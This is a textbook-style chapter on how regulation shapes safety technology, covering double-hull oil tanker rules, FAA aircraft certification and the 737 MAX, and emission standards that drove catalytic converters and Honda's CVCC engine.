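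### The law that followed the Exxon Valdez

In March 1989 the single-hull tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. It was then the largest tanker spill in American waters, and the cleanup cost more than $2 billion. Worldwide, it ranks only 36th among tanker spills since 1967, according to *Oil Tanker Spill Statistics 2025* by ITOPF, the tanker owners' spill-response organization. *A Review of Double Hull Tanker Oil Spill Prevention Considerations* (DeCola, 2009) summarizes a Coast Guard study, which estimated that a double bottom would have reduced the spill by 25% to 60%.

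In August 1990 Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act, which required tankers ordered after June 1990 to have double hulls to carry oil in American waters. Older ships had to leave the trade on a timetable that depended on their size and age. For large tankers with a plain single hull, the age limit fell from 28 years in 1995 to 23 in 2000. Ships with a double bottom or double sides were allowed five more years. Plain single-hull tankers of any age could not stay in the trade after 2010, nor could those with a double bottom or double sides after 2015.

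A large single-hull tanker built in 1985 could therefore work until 2008, which gave its owner time to recover most of the investment. But the act also let single-hull ships unload offshore until 2015, either at a deepwater oil port or into smaller vessels in designated areas. According to the National Academies, this nearly canceled the age limits for the largest tankers. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Oil Pollution Act of 1990 Phase-out Requirements for Single Hull Tank Vessels* (2000) closed another possible gap, confirming that owners could not gain extra years by adding only double sides or a double bottom to an old ship.

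The act also raised the liability limit for large tankers from $150 to $1,200 per gross ton, a measure of a ship's internal volume. For a ship the size of the *Exxon Valdez*, the limit rose from about $14 million to $114 million, still only 6% of what the *Exxon Valdez* cleanup cost. But the limit did not apply after gross negligence or a breach of federal safety rules, and states could impose unlimited liability of their own. Owners also had to prove that they could pay up to the federal limit. A tax on oil financed a fund that covered some of the remaining damage.

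Some large oil companies left the tanker business, partly to avoid the higher liability, and independent owners took a larger share of the trade. If those owners had fewer assets, the act moved some of the risk to firms that could not pay for a disaster (the judgment-proof problem again). The mutual insurers that covered most shipowners refused to provide the required guarantees, but new specialist companies provided them. Jin and Kite-Powell (1999) model the trade-off for a country that relies on foreign tankers. A higher liability limit makes owners pay for more of the damage but also leads them to send fewer ships, so the best limit is not necessarily the highest.

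### Why one importer could move the world's fleet

The United States had asked for double bottoms at international conferences in 1973 and 1978, and other countries had refused. In 1990 it acted before seeking agreement, then in November proposed a worldwide rule to the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that regulates shipping. In March 1992 the IMO adopted a rule for tankers ordered after 6 July 1993 and also required existing single-hull ships to be retired or converted by the age of 30.

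More than 80% of the tankers that called at American ports flew foreign flags, so a rule for American ships alone would have missed most of them. A rule for every visiting tanker could reach much of the world fleet, because about 40% of the world's 3,300 larger tankers visited the United States each year, the National Research Council reports. Many others might need to visit later, since tankers change routes as freight rates change and often work for more than 20 years.

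Suppose a double hull adds $10 million to the price of a tanker. Spread over 20 years at 12% interest, that is about $1.3 million a year. If the ship earns $40,000 a day, the owner recovers this cost if access to American ports prevents about 33 idle days a year. A single-hull ship would also be harder to sell, since the next owner could not use it in American ports. The double hull can therefore pay for itself even on a ship that seldom visits the United States. By 1994 the double-hull share of the fleet had risen to 10%, and the National Academies expected nearly all tankers to have double hulls by about 2020.

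This kind of leverage depends on how easily producers can serve the strict market separately. A shipowner cannot add a second hull for one voyage, and an inspector can see whether a ship has one. But owners could send their old single-hull ships elsewhere, which gave other importing countries a reason to match the American rule, much as trade limits on CFCs gave countries a reason to join the Montreal Protocol.

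Two accidents off Europe led to tighter rules on single-hull tankers. In December 1999 the *Erika*, a 24-year-old single-hull tanker carrying heavy fuel oil, broke up off Brittany. The IMO responded in 2001 with a faster timetable for removing most single-hull tankers by 2015. In November 2002 the *Prestige*, another old single-hull ship, sank off Spain after spilling oil along the coast. Steamship Mutual (2003), a shipping insurer, reports that Spain then passed its own ban on entry.

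The European Union proposed a faster timetable to the IMO in April 2003 but acted before the IMO decided. An EU regulation kept single-hull ships carrying heavy oil out of EU ports from that October and banned tankers more than 23 years old (European Parliament, 2003). In December the IMO moved its main deadline for single-hull tankers from 2015 to 2010 (Oil & Gas Journal, *International Maritime Organization agrees to ban single-hull tankers by 2010*, 2003). Countries could still let some of their ships trade until 2015, but according to the IMO's *Construction Requirements for Oil Tankers*, other countries could refuse entry to exempted ships carrying heavy oil.

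Some owners were still resisting double hulls in 2006. Marine Link's *Shipowners Balk at Double-hull Tankers Cost* (2006) describes Philippine owners asking for more time because double hulls cost more to buy and maintain. Earlier that month, a single-hull tanker had sunk off the island of Guimaras and caused a massive spill.

### Whether double hulls reduced spills

*The effectiveness of double hulls in reducing vessel-accident oil spillage* (Yip, Talley and Jin, 2011) analyzed accidents that the US Coast Guard investigated between 2001 and 2008, using tobit regression, a method for outcomes with a lower limit (here, a spill of zero). It found that double hulls reduced average spill size by 62% for tankers and 20% for barges. The tanker result is close to the two-thirds reduction in oil lost that engineers had predicted from ship designs.

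The comparison includes only ships that had an accident, so it cannot show whether double-hull ships have accidents more or less often. They would need to have more than two and a half times as many to cancel the 62% reduction. Double-hull tankers were also newer on average, so some of the reduction attributed to the hull may come from better equipment or management. Finally, a few enormous spills account for most of the oil lost at sea, and eight years of American accidents provide little evidence about those.

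DeCola reviews a study by researchers in Athens that compares how much oil medium-sized tankers lost per year of service. Between 1978 and 2003, the oldest type of single-hull tanker lost 56 tonnes per ship per year, while double-hull tankers lost 0.17. But single-hull tankers with separate ballast tanks, placed to protect part of the cargo, lost only 0.86, and after 1990 they lost slightly less than double hulls. A cheaper improvement may thus have provided much of the benefit. The post-1990 comparison is fragile, however, because these single-hull tankers had about 1,300 ship-years of service in that period, and a single 30,000-tonne spill would have raised their average annual loss from 0.1 tonnes per ship to more than 23.

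ITOPF's worldwide figures show a long decline:

| Period | Spills of 7 tonnes or more | Oil lost (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1990s | 358 | 1,134,000 |
| 2000s | 181 | 196,000 |
| 2010s | 63 | 164,000 |
| 2020–25 | 43 | 42,000 |

Tankers spilled about 3.3 million tonnes of oil in the 1970s, and roughly two-thirds of the decline from then to the 2010s had happened by the 1990s, when most tankers still had single hulls. In American waters there was no tanker or barge spill of more than a million gallons from 1991 to 1995, the longest such period since records began in 1973. The double-hull rule cannot explain this, because it did not force any ships to retire until 1995. The National Research Council gives more credit to port inspections, stricter checks by the companies that hired tankers, and owners' fear of liability. Those measures could change how existing ships operated, whereas the hull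 rule depended on new ships being built.

### Whether they were worth the money

In 1991 the National Research Council estimated that double hulls would add $712 million a year to the cost of American oil transport and prevent the loss of 3,300 to 5,300 tons of oil in a typical year. That is $134,000 to $216,000 per ton of oil saved. Studies of earlier spills put cleanup and environmental damage at $12,000 to $68,000 per ton. The cost of double hulls would fall within that range, to $25,000 to $40,000 per ton saved, only in a year as bad as 1989.

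*The economics of double-hulled tankers* (Brown and Savage, 1996) also found that the costs of double hulls exceeded their benefits. In its most likely scenario, the benefits were 20% of the costs. They were still less than half the costs even if double hulls prevented every spill from groundings and collisions, and each gallon of that oil would have done as much damage as a gallon from the *Exxon Valdez*.

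These results depend on how much people value an unspoiled coast they never visit. In 1992, economists led by Richard Carson used a household survey to estimate that Americans would pay about $2.8 billion to prevent another spill like the *Exxon Valdez*. Adding this to the cleanup cost gives about $135,000 per ton of oil spilled, which barely reaches the low end of the council's cost range. But most spills happen in places people value less, so the double-hull rule probably cost more than the damage it prevented. It passed anyway, because a disaster had made the harm vivid and the cost was too small for drivers to notice in the price of gas.

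### One approved design

Critics also objected that Congress had chosen a design instead of setting a limit on spills. The main alternative was the mid-deck tanker, which has double sides, a single bottom and a horizontal deck halfway up its tanks. If the bottom is punctured, water pressure keeps the oil in. Suppose a single-bottom tanker without this deck floats 16 meters deep and carries oil 22 meters high. The oil presses down on the bottom with about 19 tonnes per square meter and the sea pushes up with about 16, so oil flows out of a hole until its level has dropped by about three meters. With the deck, the oil in the lower tank presses down with only about 9.5 tonnes per square meter, so seawater flows in instead.

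The mid-deck tanker could therefore spill less than a double hull in a hard grounding. But it would leak at least a little whenever its bottom was pierced, and waves or a falling tide could wash out more. The National Research Council's 1991 committee disagreed about whether to treat the two designs as equivalent. The IMO accepted both, while American law accepted only the double hull. The U.S. Coast Guard explained in *Double Hull Standards for Vessels Carrying Oil in Bulk* (1995) that it had found no other design as good as the double hull at preventing spills from groundings, and that only Congress could approve an alternative. A mid-deck ship would have been shut out of American ports, so owners had little reason to order one. By controlling access to its ports, the United States had spread its choice of technology along with its safety goal.

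Requiring a specific design also did not guarantee a good result. Some builders saved money by leaving out the wall that normally divides the cargo tanks lengthwise. According to the National Academies, such ships would spill about twice as much on average as double-hull ships with the wall, and some could become unstable while loading. More than half of double-hull tankers below the largest sizes had this layout, and it met every rule then in force. The Academies recommended standards based on expected spillage and stability, which would have ruled out bad double hulls and let better designs compete.

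### Corrosion between the hulls

Double hulls are also harder to maintain. DeCola cites estimates that the coated surface inside the ballast tanks can be more than eight times as large as in the oldest single-hull designs, and that structural stresses can be 30% higher. Rust or small cracks can let oil seep into the space between the hulls, where its vapor may explode. Terhune (2011), in *Tanker Technology*, written for a Canadian environmental group, points out that such a leak may go unnoticed because the oil doesn't show on the water, as it would with a single hull. She also warns against treating the design as a cure-all, since human error causes most spills.

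These dangers are real, but nothing in the spill record so far suggests that they have outweighed the benefits. The IMO introduced standards for ballast-tank coatings in 2008, and new tankers have needed gas detectors since 2012. These measures depend on owners inspecting and repairing their ships, and a double hull needs more of this work as it ages.

### The shadow fleet

Since 2022 hundreds of aging tankers have passed to owners who may not provide that care. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the G7 countries and the European Union barred their shipping companies and insurers from handling Russian crude sold above a set price, at first $60 a barrel. Russia and its traders assembled a "shadow fleet" of old tankers to carry this oil. Many of the ships belong to shell companies, fly the flags of countries that supervise them loosely, and have insurance that may not pay. Iran and Venezuela had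 used similar ships for years.

The hull rule itself has largely held. Most of these ships date from after the mid-1990s, so they have double hulls, and an owner looking for a cheap old tanker can hardly find a large single-hull one. A feature built into a ship remains when the owner stops caring about Western ports, but insurance, inspection and maintenance lapse because someone has to keep paying for them.

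In May 2023 the *Pablo*, an empty tanker built in 1997, exploded off Malaysia and killed three of its crew, and no insurer came forward to pay for the wreck. In January 2025 the *Eventin* lost power and drifted off the German coast carrying about 99,000 tons of oil. None of it spilled, but if it had, Germany would have had trouble finding anyone to pay for the damage.

ITOPF (2026) counts an average of seven spills a year worldwide in the 2020s, compared with 6.3 in the 2010s. The difference is too small to show that the shadow fleet has increased spills, and the figures do not separate shadow-fleet ships from others.

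By the end of 2025 the European Union had banned nearly 600 ships from its ports. The ban put little pressure on many of them, because they carry oil from Russia to India and China and only need to pass Europe's coasts, which the law of the sea generally allows. Ports in the countries that buy the oil have more power over these ships. In January 2025 the company that runs the main oil ports in China's Shandong province told those ports to turn away tankers under American sanctions, and traders had to look for other ships.

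## Requiring approval before sale: aircraft certification

Nobody can tell by looking at an airliner whether its controls will fail once in a thousand hours of flight or once in a billion, whereas a port inspector can see whether a tanker has a second hull. Governments therefore require the manufacturer to show that a design is safe before airlines may carry passengers in it. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then issues a *type certificate*, which approves the model's design. This puts the burden of proof on the seller, whereas leaded gasoline stayed on sale because the burden was on others to prove it harmful.

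### Why the early industry asked for rules

American airlines of the mid-1920s had trouble attracting passengers and capital. Downs, in *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926*, lists public skepticism, inadequate aircraft and the absence of liability insurance among their problems. Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, called aviation "the only industry that favors it be regulated by the government." Downs thinks Hoover exaggerated, and says the aviation lobby often could not agree on common action. But according to the FAA (2012), industry leaders pressed President Coolidge for the 1926 law because they believed the airplane could not reach its commercial potential without it.

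Passengers could not easily tell careful airlines from reckless ones, so careful airlines earned little from their extra care, and crashes by reckless airlines scared customers away from the whole industry. Federal certification gave passengers and insurers evidence of safety that an airline's own advertising could not provide.

The government issued its first regulations on the last day of 1926. The FAA's *William P. MacCracken, Jr*, a profile of the first regulator, records that the first type certificate went to the Buhl Airster, an open three-seat biplane.

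### From application to certificate

The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) divides the modern process into seven phases. The manufacturer applies and describes the aircraft. The FAA then settles which rules apply and writes special conditions for features the existing rules do not cover. The manufacturer proposes, rule by rule, the tests and calculations it will use to show compliance. The FAA audits the factory while the manufacturer builds the first aircraft. Ground and flight tests follow, and FAA pilots and engineers check the results. The last two phases produce the type certificate and a separate certificate for mass production.

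Much of the work is hazard analysis, in which engineers list the ways each system could fail, decide how bad each failure would be, and show that the worst ones are rare enough. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sets the limits in the table. The last column applies them to a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 airplanes that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 25 years, or 75 million flight hours.

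| Severity of the failure | Typical effect | Highest probability per flight hour | Expected events in the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | 75,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | 750 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | 7.5 |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the plane | 1 in 1 billion | 0.075 |

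Each limit applies to one kind of failure. If an airplane had 100 possible kinds of catastrophic failure, each exactly at the limit, the fleet would suffer 7.5 such crashes. The figure of one in a billion comes from similar arithmetic. When British officials certified the supersonic Concorde, they took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million hours and attributed roughly a tenth of them to aircraft systems. That gave a target of one per ten million hours for all system failures together. They divided this among an assumed 100 catastrophic failures, which gave one per billion hours for each.

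No manufacturer can test for a rate this low, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years. Engineers instead calculate it from the measured failure rates of parts. Suppose two separate computers each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour once in ten billion hours, well within the limit. But if one failure in a thousand has a cause that disables both, such as a fire or a shared software error, both fail about once in 100 million hours, ten times as often as the limit allows.

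The FAA therefore does not rely on calculated probabilities alone. With narrow exceptions, it prohibits designs in which a single failure could be catastrophic, however improbable the manufacturer says that failure is. The agency also warns that its figures are not targets for the accident rate, and that a calculation showing a failure to be improbable carries little weight if experience shows that the failure happens.

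The FAA delegates some of the checking to manufacturers. The FAA's *Organization Designation Authorization Procedures* describes the program, which lets a company act as the agency's representative and have its employees approve tests and documents on the government's behalf. The FAA's acting head told Congress in 2019 that doing all this work in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Company engineers also often know the design better than any official could. But the company pays them and sets the schedule, which their findings may delay.

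If a certified model turns out to be dangerous, the FAA can still issue an *airworthiness directive*, an order that requires every American owner to inspect, repair or ground their aircraft.

### A warning that the ground is near

Many improvements have reached airliners through later orders of this kind, often after a crash. In the 1960s and 1970s, crews regularly flew working airplanes into hills or water they had not noticed. Don Bateman, an engineer at the company later called Sundstrand, developed a warning system that measures an airplane's height above the ground and how fast that height is shrinking. If the airplane is about to hit something, it sounds a warning to pull up.

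The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot make rules, had called for warning devices since 1969. The FAA replied that existing instruments were "safe and adequate" as long as crews kept proper cockpit discipline. The NTSB answered in April 1972 that this assumption was the problem, because in several crashes something unusual had distracted the crew from watching their altitude. That December, the crew of an Eastern Air Lines jet was busy with a faulty landing-gear light and let the plane descend into the Florida Everglades.

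The Flight Safety Foundation notes that some airlines began installing the system before they had to, and *System monitors terrain closure* (1974) reports that Douglas planned to make it standard on its DC-10. The FAA proposed requiring it in September 1974. On 1 December a TWA jet hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, and the FAA issued the final rule 17 days later. The Flight Safety Foundation's *‘Inadequacies and … a Misunderstanding’* calls this crash the impetus for the change, but the FAA had already proposed the rule, so the crash can only have hastened it.

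The FAA's *Ground Proximity Warning Systems* rule gave airlines until 1 December 1975 to install the systems on every large jet and turboprop. By that October, airlines expected to have equipped 78.5% of their fleets by the deadline, so the FAA's *Ground Proximity Warning Systems* amendment allowed extensions of up to six months.

The NTSB later calculated that such accidents fell by 75% between 1975 and 1978 among the airlines the rule covered. That figure comes from a small number of crashes, and air traffic controllers were getting a similar warning on their radar in the same years. Stronger evidence comes from *Return of the Killers* (Burin, 2006), which found that all five commercial jets that flew into terrain in 2005 came from the 8% of the world fleet without a modern warning system. If the equipment made no difference, the chance of that would be about three in a million. Airlines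 without it may also have flown to worse airports with less well-trained crews, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

The FAA at first exempted smaller turboprops from having to carry ground proximity warning systems because it thought they could climb away from danger more easily. The FAA's *Ground Proximity Warning Systems* (1990) proposed requiring the device on turboprops with ten or more seats. It cost $14,600 installed, plus $7,000 for airplanes that lacked a suitable altimeter. For 695 airplanes over ten years, the FAA estimated the total cost at $16.1 million and the benefits at $40.7 million, valuing each prevented death at $1 million.

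Operators objected that only Sundstrand made an approved system, so it could charge what it liked. According to FAA's *Ground Proximity Warning Systems* (1992), which made the requirement final, the company responded by opening its patent to everyone. The owners of the Janney coupler patent had done much the same for its coupling faces.

The first ground proximity warning system looked only straight down, so it gave little warning of a steep slope ahead. It also raised false alarms, and by 1981 the NTSB worried that pilots were reacting late because they doubted it. An enhanced version, on sale from 1997, uses satellite positioning to locate the airplane on a map of the terrain. The aviation journalist Ramon Lopez reported an average price of $92,500 per airplane, for a total of at least $600 million across the American fleet. American, Delta, United and Alaska had adopted it before the FAA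 required it in 2000. According to *Don Bateman*, an article in Flight Safety Australia, the worldwide rate of crashes into terrain fell from 1.5 per million departures in the 1960s to 0.15 in 2015, although better navigation and training also contributed.

### Twenty-one years for a safer fuel tank

In July 1996 TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747, exploded off Long Island, killing 230 people. Investigators concluded that a spark, probably from an electrical fault, had ignited vapor in the nearly empty center fuel tank. The NTSB wanted the FAA to make the vapor less flammable as well as remove possible sparks. One way to make it less flammable is *inerting*, filling the empty part of the tank with nitrogen so that too little oxygen remains for an explosion.

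Inerting saves no fuel and gives a crew no information, so airlines had no commercial reason to buy it. In 2001 an advisory group made up mostly of industry members put the cost of several inerting systems at roughly $10 billion to $20 billion and the benefits at a few hundred million. FAA engineers then found a much cheaper design. Their tests showed that cutting oxygen from 21% to about 12% was enough to protect an airliner, and that a simple filter fed with air from the engines could achieve this without heavy compressors. When the FAA proposed a rule in 2005, it estimated the cost at $808 million over 49 years, including $313 million for existing airplanes.

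The remaining dispute was over how many explosions the rule would prevent. Center tanks had exploded on three airliners between 1990 and 2001, two of them on the ground. Airlines and Airbus argued that newer rules against sparks had already removed most of the danger, but there had been too few accidents to show whether they were right.

The value placed on a life mattered almost as much. The Department of Transportation raised it from $3 million in 2005 to $5.8 million in early 2008. This increased the estimated cost of an explosion that killed 200 people from $600 million to $1.16 billion, not counting the airplane. The rule could therefore pass or fail a cost-benefit test depending on whether it prevented one large accident, and how soon. The FAA issued the rule in July 2008, although its main estimate of the benefits was only about two-thirds of the cost, which had risen to about $1 billion.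 Airlines had until the end of 2017 to finish the work.

The two devices took such different lengths of time mainly because the evidence for one was stronger. Crews flew into the ground often enough for investigators to count the accidents and see the effect of a warning. Tank explosions were so rare that the estimate of their frequency was little more than a guess, and an opponent could always choose a lower one.

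### How the market punishes a crash

Airlines and manufacturers would fit such devices without a rule if crashes cost them enough. Economists have tested this with *event studies*, which compare the change in a company's share price after a crash with the change expected from the stock market's movement that day. Suppose a share usually moves 1.2% for every 1% move in the market. If the market rises by 0.5% on the day after a crash, we would expect the share to rise by 0.6%. If it falls by 0.4% instead, the crash has cost shareholders about 1% of the value of their shares.

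Severin Borenstein and Martin Zimmerman (1988) studied 74 crashes of American airlines and found that the company lost an average of 0.94% of its value, or about $4.5 million. They judged this far smaller than the harm the crashes caused. They also found that crashes had little or no effect on passenger numbers before the government deregulated fares in 1978, and some signs of an effect afterward. Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney (1989) found that airlines lost about 2% of their value when their own pilots or mechanics were to blame for a crash, and no significant amount when they were not. Higher insurance premiums explained roughly two-fifths of the loss, which suggests that the rest reflected damage to the airline's reputation.

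Don Chance and Stephen Ferris (1987) found no average reaction in manufacturers' share prices across 46 crashes. But most crashes are not the manufacturer's fault. Andrew Chalk (1987) found that the share price fell by a few percent when evidence suggested the design was at fault.

So investors do punish companies, and they can distinguish careless companies from unlucky ones. These figures understate the penalty, since insurers pay most of the victims' claims and airlines pay for that insurance in advance. But the penalty comes only after people have died, and only if investors learn whose fault it was. Boeing's shares fell by almost 7% on the day of the first 737 MAX crash in October 2018, but reached a record high four months later.

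### The 737 MAX

In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its best-selling airliner with new engines that burned about 15% less fuel. The next summer American Airlines, until then a loyal Boeing customer, ordered 260 Airbus jets. Within weeks Boeing decided to put new engines on the 737, which the FAA had first certified in 1967, because the new airplane it had been considering would have taken years longer. The rules let a manufacturer amend an old certificate and meet the latest standards mainly for the parts it changes. Like a rule that spares equipment already in service, this gives companies a reason to extend an old design.

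Airlines also wanted pilots to move from the older 737 to the MAX after a short computer course, because simulator sessions cost money and take crews off flights. Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane, or $150 million on the airline's first order of 150, if the FAA required simulator training. This gave Boeing a financial reason to avoid new features that pilots would have to practice.

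The larger engines sat farther forward and tended to push the nose up in some steep maneuvers. Boeing added software called MCAS, which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose back down. Boeing first designed it only for rare high-speed maneuvers, and it needed signals from two kinds of sensor. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, let it move the tail about four times as far, and left it dependent on a single sensor that measures the angle of the oncoming air. The airplane had two of these sensors, but MCAS read only one at a time. If that sensor failed, the software could push the nose down repeatedly.

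The FAA's rules did not allow a single failure that could destroy the airplane. Boeing had rated a false activation in normal flight as only "major" because it assumed that pilots would recognize it and respond within about four seconds. In one of Boeing's simulator tests in 2012, a pilot took more than ten seconds and called the result catastrophic.

Delegation helped keep this from the FAA. In 2013 Boeing employees noted that describing MCAS as a new function might bring more certification work and training, and decided to play it down outside the company. A Boeing engineer who represented the FAA agreed. In 2016 the FAA officials who decided on pilot training did not know that MCAS had become more powerful, and they agreed to a Boeing pilot's request to leave it out of the manual. In a 2021 settlement Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency. Prosecutors charged only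 one of them, and a jury acquitted him.

On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and 189 people died. The FAA ordered airlines to remind pilots how to stop the tail stabilizer if it moved on its own, but let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. An internal FAA analysis that December estimated that, without a fix, about 15 more would crash over the 45-year life of a fleet of 4,800. If each flew 3,000 hours a year, that is about 23 crashes per billion hours, 23 times the limit for a catastrophic failure. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in much the same way, killing 157 people and bringing the total to 346. The FAA grounded the model on 13 March, after other countries had done so.

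The MAX did not fly passengers in the United States again until December 2020. MCAS now compares readings from both sensors and activates only once per event, and pilots must train for it in a simulator. The crashes cost Boeing more than $20 billion in compensation, fines and other direct expenses. Avoiding a loss that large would have justified almost any precaution, but Boeing's managers had underestimated the risk of a crash.

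### Reform, and its limits

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about safety-critical systems and any later changes to them. The FAA approves the individual employees who act on its behalf, and it must review new safety-critical features before it can delegate decisions about them. The act also required the agency to make applicants document failure modes and how long pilots take to respond, and the FAA did so in its 2024 guidance.

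Boeing still had manufacturing problems after these changes. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX over Oregon because workers had not put back four bolts. A month later an expert panel created under the act reported that Boeing's employees did not always trust the company's channels for raising safety concerns. The FAA capped MAX production at 38 a month and raised the limit to 42 in October 2025. That autumn it also let Boeing resume issuing final safety certificates for some individual airplanes, with the company and the agency doing the job in alternate weeks. The FAA had taken this task away from Boeing for the MAX in 2019. In November 2025 a judge dismissed the criminal case against Boeing at the Justice Department's request, after the company agreed to pay or invest $1.1 billion.

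### What the examiner has to be able to do

Approval before sale works best where an examiner can measure how often things fail. Engineers can test how quickly parts wear out and combine those rates into a forecast for the whole airplane. Software has no comparable rate, because it repeats the same mistake whenever the same conditions occur. MCAS, the flight-control software that contributed to two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, did what its programmers intended. For complex software, the FAA relies on checks of how the company developed it, which are weaker evidence than measured failure rates. Proposals to license AI models before release face a more severe version of this problem.

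Forecasts also need correcting, so someone has to investigate accidents and publish the causes. It helps if the investigator is not the regulator. The NTSB could keep telling the FAA that it was wrong about ground warnings because the NTSB, unlike the FAA, had not approved the cockpits. Reports of near misses are just as useful, and airlines and the government collect them by promising not to punish the pilots who file them.

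The examiner must also be independent of the manufacturer when deciding how severe a failure would be, because every later test depends on that decision. The government should therefore make it, though company staff can safely do much of the routine checking. The examiner should also test assumptions about users on ordinary users, reopen the analysis whenever the product changes, and know about any discount the manufacturer has promised a customer if the examiner adds requirements.

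## Limiting emissions and leaving the method to the firm: catalytic converters and scrubbers

Aviation regulators have to study an airplane's design because nobody can measure a failure that should happen once in a billion hours. Pollution is easier to regulate because instruments can measure what leaves a tailpipe or a chimney. A government can therefore set a performance standard and accept any method that meets it, including one nobody has invented yet. The American tanker law, by contrast, required a specific design and excluded another that might have spilled less oil.

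A government can even set a limit that no product on sale can meet, which economists call *technology forcing*. Each firm must then either pay for research or gamble that the government will postpone the limit. If the research is sure to work, it is worth paying for when

p × L > R

where p is the probability that the government enforces the limit on time, L is what the firm would lose by not being ready, and R is the cost of the research. If R is $100 million and L is $1 billion, the firm should do the research once p exceeds 10%. But p depends on what the firms do. A government can hardly shut down a whole industry, so p is low if they all fail, and it rises for everyone as soon as one of them succeeds.

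### Ninety percent by 1975

By the early 1950s researchers had linked Los Angeles smog to car exhaust. Car buyers had little reason to pay for cleaner exhaust, since other people breathed nearly all of it. Johnson reports in *Regulating and Re-regulating the Automobile* that in 1970 the president of the automotive engineers' society wrote that government had to shape the market because buyers would not choose to pay more for cleaner cars.

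In January 1969 the Justice Department sued the four big American carmakers and their trade association for "hindering and delaying" pollution controls since 1953, as Time's *Autos* reported. The government said they had agreed not to compete in developing or installing the equipment. An episode in California made the charge plausible. The carmakers had said they could not fit exhaust controls before their 1967 models, but after the state approved four devices from outside suppliers in 1964, they equipped their 1966 models with controls of their own.

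The companies settled that October without a trial or any finding of guilt. The settlement barred them from sharing confidential research on emission controls and from taking joint positions before regulators, according to the Environmental Law Reporter (1982). But Vinsel argues in *Establishing the State of the Art* that it also left the EPA without information, which the agency then had to gather through its own studies and hearings.

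The Clean Air Act of 1970 required 90% cuts in carbon monoxide and unburned fuel emissions by the 1975 models, and in nitrogen oxides by the 1976 models. Congress left the method to the carmakers. The EPA could grant a one-year delay if a company had tried in good faith and the technology was not available. A company that missed the standard without a delay faced a fine of up to $10,000 per car, more than most cars cost. A fine that large would have closed the industry, so carmakers had reason to doubt that any government would impose it.

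Most of them worked on the *catalytic converter*, in which exhaust passes over a thin coating of platinum and palladium. These metals help carbon monoxide and unburned fuel react with oxygen to form carbon dioxide and water:

2CO + O₂ → 2CO₂

The engineer Eugene Houdry had patented a converter in 1956, but lead in gasoline ruined it.

In 1972 the carmakers applied for a delay. A GM vice president warned that putting converters on every 1975 model could conceivably stop the company's production. The EPA refused the delay, but in February 1973 a federal appeals court told it to reconsider, reasoning that wrongly refusing a delay could do more damage than wrongly granting one. In April the EPA postponed the limits by a year, but set interim limits strict enough that most 1975 cars still needed converters. That summer it also delayed the nitrogen oxide limit.

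Production did not stop. The 1975 models used less fuel than the previous year's, because engineers could tune the engines for efficiency and let the converter clean up the exhaust. Congress relaxed the nitrogen oxide limit from 0.4 to 1.0 grams per mile, and further delays put off the full limits until 1980 and 1981. By then carmakers had the three-way converter, which also breaks down nitrogen oxides. *How California's war on smog and its ambitious car pollution rules made* (Resilience, 2026) reports that today's cars are 99% cleaner than those of 1970.

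### Honda and the claim of impossibility

Honda had made cars only since 1963. According to *Honda Motor Company's CVCC Engine* (Abernathy and Ronan, 1980), the company needed a major innovation to compete with Toyota and Nissan, and put about 70% of its research staff to work on a cleaner engine.

In Honda's engine, the spark plug ignites a small amount of fuel-rich mixture in a separate chamber. The flame then spreads to a much leaner mixture in the main cylinder. The lean mixture burns at a lower peak temperature, which limits nitrogen oxides, but for long enough to consume most of the fuel and carbon monoxide. The EPA tested cars with the engine in late 1972. The table gives the results in grams per mile.

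| | Unburned fuel | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average conventional engine | 3.9 | 21.0 | 3.2 |
| Honda, low mileage | 0.21 | 1.96 | 0.81 |
| Honda, high mileage | 0.26 | 2.57 | 0.98 |
| Limit for 1975 | 0.41 | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| Original limit for 1976 | 0.41 | 3.4 | 0.4 |

Ford objected that the EPA had tested only light cars. Engineers at Ford and GM also said the engine used 25% more fuel and lost 25% of its power. Honda responded by fitting its cylinder heads to two GM cars. In a Chevrolet Vega, carbon monoxide fell from 10.6 grams per mile to 2.9, and fuel economy rose slightly. A V-8 Impala also met the 1975 limits. But Ford was right that the engine could not meet the original 1976 limit for nitrogen oxides.

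Honda's success disproved the claim that nobody could meet the 1975 limits, but it did not prove that GM could redesign millions of large engines in two years, which is partly why the carmakers still won their delay. They now had to argue about time and money, though, and the EPA could check their claims against a competitor's results. Honda also withdrew its own request for a delay, as Time reported, since it stood to gain if the limits took effect on schedule.

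The Civic met the emissions limits without a catalytic converter, and because Congress had not required converters, Honda could sell the car in the United States without adding one. From 1974 to 1977, the EPA rated the Civic the most fuel-efficient of about 300 models. Honda started using converters in the 1980s, when the limits became stricter.

### Scrubbers, required and optional

Burning coal releases sulfur dioxide, which harms people's lungs and causes acid rain, often hundreds of miles away. A *scrubber* removes it by spraying the flue gas with a mixture of water and ground limestone:

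CaCO₃ + SO₂ + ½O₂ + 2H₂O → CaSO₄·2H₂O + CO₂

The solid product of a scrubber is gypsum, which some plants sell for wallboard. British power stations had scrubbers in the 1930s. But a scrubber for a large plant can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and many utilities could reduce emissions more cheaply by buying coal with less sulfur.

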